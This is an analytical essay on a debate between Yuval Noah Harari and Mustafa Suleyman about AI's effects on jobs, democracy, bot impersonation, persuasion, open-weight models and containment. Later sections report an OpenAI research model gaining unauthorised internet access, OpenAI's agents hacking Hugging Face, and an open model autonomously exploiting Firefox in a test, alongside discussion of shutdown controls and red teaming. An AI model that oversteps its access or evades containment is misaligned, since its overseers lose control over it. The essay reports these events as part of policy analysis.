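Harari considered geography an even bigger problem than time. He said California might need many more engineers and yoga trainers while automation left Guatemala or Pakistan with no need for textile workers. Suleyman's answer was redistribution, but Harari doubted that the US government would tax companies in California and send the money abroad to retrain unemployed textile workers.

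His example of textile workers was a poor one, because robots still struggle to handle soft cloth and today's AI is much better at desk work. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimated that generative AI could affect about 34% of jobs in rich countries but only 11% in the poorest. In poorer countries, the workers most at risk are those who do office work for foreign clients, such as many of the roughly 1.8 million people employed in call centres and similar businesses in the Philippines. In October 2025 the World Bank found that South Asian job listings for the work AI could most easily replace had fallen by about 20% relative to other listings since ChatGPT appeared. This resembles the American decline in hiring, although a fall in listings does not necessarily mean a fall in jobs.

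Harari was right about Washington. In 2025 the Trump administration abandoned an international agreement on a minimum tax for large companies and cancelled most US foreign aid programmes. Since January 2026 the United States has even taxed cash that migrants send home, which families in Guatemala depend on. Suleyman could reply that cheap AI will bring medical advice and teaching to poor countries without anybody's permission. That may well happen, but it would not replace the export earnings of a country whose call centres had closed.

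### Democracy as a conversation

Minton Beddoes recalled Harari's view that liberal democracy grew out of the Industrial Revolution, and asked whether it would survive if AI fundamentally changed the economy. Harari had argued in *Homo Deus* (2016) that states came to value ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers and soldiers. On that view, mass unemployment would threaten people's rights even if they received generous benefits. In the debate, however, he answered by discussing information technology.

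Harari repeated his essay's point that democracy is a conversation. Ancient Athenians could hold it face to face, but he knew of no democracy before the nineteenth century that spanned a large country, because millions of people had no way of talking to one another. Newspapers, and later the telegraph, radio and television, made that possible. The conversation has since moved online, where he feared that faked recordings and bots posing as people would destroy the trust it depends on.

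Much of this is plausible, but people who can't trust strangers online may still trust a newspaper or a friend. For most of the history that Harari describes, citizens followed national debates through editors and broadcasters whose names they knew. If anonymous accounts became worthless, readers might go back to those sources. This would hurt people without access to them, but it would not end democracy.

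Harari's evidence also suggests that bots are not the main cause. He complained that Americans could no longer agree on who had won the last election, and admitted he was not sure why. A March 2023 CNN poll, which a reader quoted on Econlib, found that 63% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents thought Joe Biden had not legitimately won in 2020. They formed that belief before chatbots could write convincingly, with encouragement from the losing candidate. In London in October 2026, Harari made the same complaint about failed conversation, according to The Nerve. If trust can break down without bots posing as people, banning such bots will not restore it.

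Suleyman replied that societies had faced something similar when blogs, podcasts and social media gave hundreds of millions of people the power to broadcast. Many had feared that this would destroy trust in the established media, but he thought people had adapted "incredibly well" and had learned to dismiss nonsense. That is hard to reconcile with his answer a few minutes later, when Minton Beddoes asked about the nation state and he described it as struggling with a lack of trust, huge polarisation and a breakdown of the political process.

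### Counterfeit people

Harari compared fake people to fake money. He said the technology for counterfeiting has always existed, and the financial system survived only because governments imposed very strict rules against it. Now that fake people can be created, he argued, governments must ban them too. In July 2023 he had proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who let such bots operate unchecked, as Vanham and Gordon reported. That is also the maximum sentence for counterfeiting under US federal law.

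The comparison fits the kind of harm involved. One forged note costs its victim a few dollars, but enough of them make everyone suspicious of every note. Similarly, a bot can damage a discussion without persuading anybody, by giving people a reason to doubt whoever they talk to.

A ban on bots that pose as people would be harder to enforce than a ban on counterfeit money. A central bank issues all genuine notes and can build security features into them, but no institution does the same for people. Reliably checking that an account belongs to a human would require some form of identification, which could expose dissidents and others who need anonymity. Shopkeepers have a reason to check notes because they lose money if they accept a forgery, while social media companies may profit from bot activity.

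Unlike a forged banknote, which is worthless, an argument from a bot may be sound. In an Econlib discussion of Harari's essay, a reader called MarkW wrote that content is either persuasive or not, whoever produced it. He has a point about arguments, but not about testimony. If a thousand accounts report that a polling station has closed, it matters whether any of them belongs to a person who was there.

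People's own precautions, as well as strict rules, have helped protect money from counterfeiting. Before the American Civil War, hundreds of banks issued their own notes and forgeries were common. Shopkeepers subscribed to printed guides, called counterfeit detectors, to help them recognise bad notes, and the economy kept growing. This supports Suleyman's belief that people adapt, although the country eventually introduced a national currency and set up the Secret Service to protect it.

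Suleyman also supported a ban, but his example was a bot impersonating a real person, a digital Zanny Minton Beddoes talking nonsense on Twitter. Harari was mainly worried about bots that pretend to be people who do not exist. In those cases, there is no real person who can complain to a court about being imitated.

Harari and Suleyman also agreed that bots have no right to freedom of speech. But the people who operate bots do have that right, so this settles less than it appears to. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, ruling that it violated the First Amendment.

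### Elections and persuasion

In his essay, Harari had asked readers to imagine AI's effect on the 2024 American presidential election. Minton Beddoes told him that The Economist had examined the question and expected AI to make little difference to elections in the short term, but only because trust was already so low.

The forecast held up well in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI-generated content from elections around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar material cheaply without AI. Their sample contained only cases that somebody had noticed, so they can't rule out successful fakes that went undetected.

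Experiments in which chatbots talk to voters are more worrying. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 election. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect measured for television advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. The chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were false.

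These participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and most voters would not. MarkW had raised this objection in 2023, writing that "attention is scarce, not text" and asking how a bot would ever get him to listen. Another reader, Dylan, answered that swindlers already spend weeks befriending people who reply to "wrong number" texts, and that AI could do this work for almost nothing. The experiments don't settle whether a bot could get voters to listen, because the researchers recruited the participants.

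In October 2026, OpenAI described two influence campaigns whose accounts it had banned, The Record reported. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. Those comments most resembled the flood of bots that Harari feared, and they seem to have been the least successful part. OpenAI can only see campaigns that use its own products, so its account would not include operators who run open-weight models on their own computers.

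### Laws on disclosure and impersonation

Several governments have adopted part of what Harari and Suleyman wanted by requiring some disclosure of AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. South Korea has had a disclosure law since January 2026, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that hide their artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote, so a version of Harari's rule was already law there when he proposed it. A newer California law covers companion chatbots.

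Laws against impersonating real people are patchier. In February 2024, the US communications regulator ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices are illegal without the recipient's consent. The ruling came after a recorded call in a cloned Biden voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Tennessee protects people's voices against unauthorised imitation, and a 2025 federal law forbids publishing sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. China requires a person's consent before anyone uses AI to alter their face or voice.

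Disclosure laws can keep people from mistaking an AI for a human, but even with perfect compliance, they may do little to make AI less persuasive. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that effect, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

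## Whether AI can be contained, and by whom

Minton Beddoes called remedies the most important part of the conversation and asked Suleyman about the ten-point plan that closes *The Coming Wave*. The plan works outwards from the engineers who build AI to the public. Suleyman and Bhaskar want (1) a safety research programme on the scale of Apollo, (2) audits that let outsiders check developers' claims, (3) pressure on choke points, such as the few companies that make advanced chips, to gain time, (4) critics who help to build the technology, (5) companies with aims besides profit, (6) governments that understand AI well enough to build, license and tax it, (7) treaties, (8) a culture in which developers admit failures, (9) a popular movement that demands control, and (10) coherence, so that the other nine steps reinforce one another.

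### What Suleyman proposed on stage

On stage, Suleyman offered a shorter list, beginning with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for example by pressing it for instructions on making a chemical weapon. He wanted developers to do this in the open. He said he was a huge fan of the open-source community as it then was, because its members could see for themselves how hard it is to get frightening abilities out of a model.

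Suleyman also wanted companies to tell their competitors about the flaws they find. His precedent was aviation, where competitors all over the world learn from a serious incident. But nobody can hide a plane crash, and an independent agency usually investigates it, whereas a developer may be the only one who knows that its model misbehaved in a test. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, and California passed a similar rule in 2025, but neither requires developers to tell their competitors.

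Suleyman thought that nobody should use AI for electioneering, because the models were not yet reliable. In Wiblin's interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said a chatbot should refuse to say whom it would vote for, or even to describe the difference between two candidates. He accepted that voters would lose useful information and that campaigners could turn to open models instead.

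Suleyman wanted the strictest controls on autonomy and on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own code or builds better AI. He said companies experimenting with either should expect licences, audits and independent oversight, much as developers of nuclear technology do. He praised the EU's AI Act, then a draft, for setting rules according to risk. According to VoiceTube's captions, he also proposed an international panel to establish what AI could do, modelled on the IPCC, the UN body that assesses research on climate change. He would give such experts access to everything in his company if they were trusted and impartial.

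Suleyman justified this caution with the precautionary principle, the rule that a possibly dangerous step should wait until people understand its risks, even if that means forgoing some benefits. He said some benefits might have to wait a few years. But he did not apply the principle to model size. He told Wiblin that within 18 months Inflection would be training models 100 times larger than the best models at the time, and that he didn't think a training run on that scale was dangerous in itself.

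### Models that anyone can download

Minton Beddoes asked what would stop an angry teenager in a small town from using an open model to shut down the local hospital. Suleyman said there was no easy answer. As in his book, he expected the technology to spread, saying that its destiny over two to four decades "has to be proliferation". He had said earlier that open models were about 12 to 18 months behind the best models.

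This admission rules out containment in the book's full sense, at least for open models already released, because developers cannot recall them. In *AI's Wave*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether any conceivable nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI projects everywhere. They wonder whether Suleyman shares the pessimism aversion he finds in others.

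They also criticize the comparison with Apollo, borrowing the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was a hard engineering problem with a clear endpoint, while making AI safe also requires rivals with different interests to cooperate, and nobody can say when the job is done. The book concedes that there is no functional "we" to carry out its plan, but proposes building one. The objection does not apply to all ten steps, since a reliable off switch, for example, is an engineering problem. It is much stronger against the steps that call for treaties and coherence.

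The best defence of the book is that containment can work by delay. If the leading companies keep a dangerous ability to themselves for a year, defenders can use it during that time to find and repair weaknesses, so that it does less harm once everyone has it. Suleyman could then accept that every model eventually spreads and still hope to contain each one for long enough. How much this helps depends on the length of the delay, which turned out to be much shorter than he said.

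Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, so Suleyman's estimate was out of date within a year of the debate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach the same scores earlier with models they keep private, so defenders may have somewhat longer than these lags.

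The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the teenager would be working. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But the lag doesn't show what an attacker's model can do, which is what a hospital has to worry about. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

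Breaking into a browser in a test falls far short of shutting down a hospital, but a determined teenager could raise $1,000. The result also suggests getting fixes to users faster as a remedy. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, still campaigns for open models. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the strain on security teams after a run of serious disclosures that October looked like "the system working", since more people were now trying to patch the internet.

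Delay helps much less against the book's most frightening example, an engineered pathogen. A software company can send out a repair in days, but even a fast vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Suleyman told Minton Beddoes that a desktop synthesiser costing about $20,000 could already help someone make molecules more transmissible or lethal than Covid. The synthesiser may be easier to contain than an AI model, because governments can license its sale and require suppliers to screen orders, but can do nothing about a model saved on a laptop.

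Suleyman also misjudged how soon the problem would arrive. He told Wiblin he was worried about "naive open source" in 20 years' time, meaning models two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023. In the same answer, he said he expected companies to train models three orders of magnitude larger within three years. If open models follow a few months behind, the danger he described was about three years away rather than 20.

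### Restraint in an arms race

Harari thought people could find ways to contain AI if they faced it together, but that this would become "almost impossible" if they were divided and in an arms race. Minton Beddoes asked whether it is sensible for a country to rule out a capability if the other side will not.

Suleyman replied that the West should stand behind its values and refuse to join a race to the bottom. He admitted that this did not answer the point that others would go ahead anyway. He said UN negotiators had spent over 20 years on lethal autonomous weapons and had barely agreed on a definition. (The talks began in 2014, but his point about their progress was fair.) He was more hopeful about domestic rules, saying that a drone could already navigate London by itself but society had decided not to allow it. Harari completely agreed that willing countries should adopt rules without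 the others, and gave a ban on bots that impersonate people as his example.

Harari and Suleyman chose examples that suit their conclusion. A ban on bots or on drones over London protects the country that adopts it, whatever other countries do. Giving up a dangerous line of research doesn't offer the same protection, because if the United States renounced recursive self-improvement and China did not, Americans would still have to live with whatever the Chinese built. A coalition of the willing can therefore deal with most of the harms to democracy that Harari described, but not with the loss of control that worried him more.

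The existing coalition is also loose. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

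Rivalry between companies causes similar trouble. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI, and his competitors Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused, citing liability and competition. Within days, plaintiffs were making the same argument in an antitrust suit against four of his rivals (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*). Industry insiders told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety.

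OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are containment during development, much as the book describes it. The pause shows that a company can stop in the middle of a race, at least for 11 days. But OpenAI decided by itself when the danger had passed, and a six-month pause would have been a much harder test of Harari's claim.

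The United States could probably pause AI development for longer than its companies tend to suggest. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Suleyman and Bhaskar wanted to use chips as a choke point. Yet Kimi is three months behind even though China has much less hardware, which suggests that controlling chips gains less time than they hoped.

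Time matters most for recursive self-improvement, because the first developer to achieve it might pull away from everyone else. Suleyman described it as an AI that defines its own goals, acquires resources and updates its own code. Nobody has announced such a system, but AI already does much of the work of AI research. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended research problems. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by 24 recruited experts. People set the problems, so this is still some way from the AI Suleyman described. But the change is gradual, and his licensing scheme needs a threshold at which a company must apply for a licence.

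Some American politicians would go further than licences. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and certain systems that might lead to it, and to pause advanced development. It has not become law. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Either law would bind laboratories in California but not those in Beijing, so Minton Beddoes's question applies to both.

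### Who would do the checking

Harari preferred new, "living" institutions that could understand fast developments and react as they happened to rigid rules. He said that only the companies building AI really understood it, while most governments seemed clueless and universities had far less money and talent. The new institutions would need skilled people, resources and public trust, and he did not know whether societies could create such institutions.

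Within two months of the debate, Britain turned a task force with £100 million of funding into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. This is quite close to what Harari asked for, and it answers his charge that governments know nothing. But the institute needs developers' consent to access models before release, and it can't stop them from releasing a model.

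The EU's AI Act has the opposite strengths. Regulators can fine developers of general-purpose models, and since August 2025 the Act has required those with the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks. It bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates others. It doesn't ban capabilities such as autonomy, although Suleyman seemed to think it did. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators had to add the rules for general-purpose models later. Companies were due to comply with most of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, in August 2026, but in May the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline to December 2027. This history makes Harari's doubts about rigid regulation look reasonable.

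The scientific panel Suleyman proposed now exists in two versions. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. That month the UN General Assembly also appointed a scientific panel of 40 members, over American opposition. Both can give governments a common set of facts, but yearly reports are slow when an open model can catch up with the most advanced ones in three months.

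Neither panel can inspect a company. Suleyman had spoken of an "investigatory power", but the IPCC, on which he modelled his proposal, has none. It reviews published research, which works for the climate because any competent scientist can measure temperatures, but many of the most important facts about AI are known only to the few companies that train frontier models. A panel would need the kind of access that Suleyman offered in 2023. That offer committed him to little, because no panel existed and he could judge for himself whether one was impartial.

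In September 2026, Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Two days later, Suleyman called on laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties", according to Herrera (2026), in *'Now's the time' for top labs to coordinate on safety*. He said that laboratories had discussed embedded evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral one, agree on what the job involved and settle the details with regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. The obstacles he described are real, but disclosing capabilities is much less than the complete access he had offered on Inflection's behalf.

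### Why Suleyman carries on

At the end of the debate, Minton Beddoes asked Suleyman why he carried on. He answered that people could get the benefits of AI while minimising the harms, and that the best thing he could do was set an example with a safe product. Pi, his company's assistant, was meant to be that product.

In a fuller defence to Wiblin, Suleyman said that the main threat was the spread of power to many people rather than the existence of large models, that other companies would build them whether or not he took part, and that by taking part he could influence the rules. Inflection had just signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House with six other companies. A reader replied that only a handful of companies were in the race, so a chief executive who wanted to reduce the risk would at least try to arrange a slowdown among them before giving up. The reader also noticed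 that Suleyman had said Pi did not generate code, which was easy to disprove. That is a reason to be wary of his claim that no attack on Pi worked.

Pi did not change the industry's direction. When Suleyman moved to Microsoft six months after the debate, most of Inflection's staff went with him, and Microsoft paid the company a reported $650 million, largely to license its technology. Inflection kept Pi running under new management but turned to selling AI to businesses. Its caution may not have caused this retreat, since Pi was free and competed with products from much richer companies. Still, a safe product can set an example only if its maker keeps competing, and Inflection competed at the frontier of AI for about two years.

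Suleyman has tried to set an example at Microsoft, which published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure even if they complete the task, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The code also forbids help with weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet training models on the code, but planned to publish a revised version late in the year and use it from 2027. Even if the training works, the code will govern only Microsoft's models.

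Suleyman told Reuters that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was "a warning shot" and that it was time for the labs to coordinate. The reader had urged roughly the same thing in 2023. That year, Suleyman had expected AI that pursues its own agenda to become a legitimate concern in eight to twelve years, and had complained that talk of superintelligence distracted policymakers.

Suleyman's position on building such systems has hardened too. In December 2025 he promised that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025). A year later he said that developers who cannot align a model, or make it reliably serve human interests, should not build it and should "stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).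 In 2023 he had defended his work partly by arguing that others would do it anyway. That argument would also excuse building a model that cannot be aligned, so he has in effect given it up for the most dangerous cases.

Suleyman's new rule is better, but hard to follow. Developers learn whether they can align a model largely by training and testing it. OpenAI's research model had already reached the internet when the company stopped. A developer that follows the rule will often have to abandon a model after paying for most of it, while its competitors continue with theirs.
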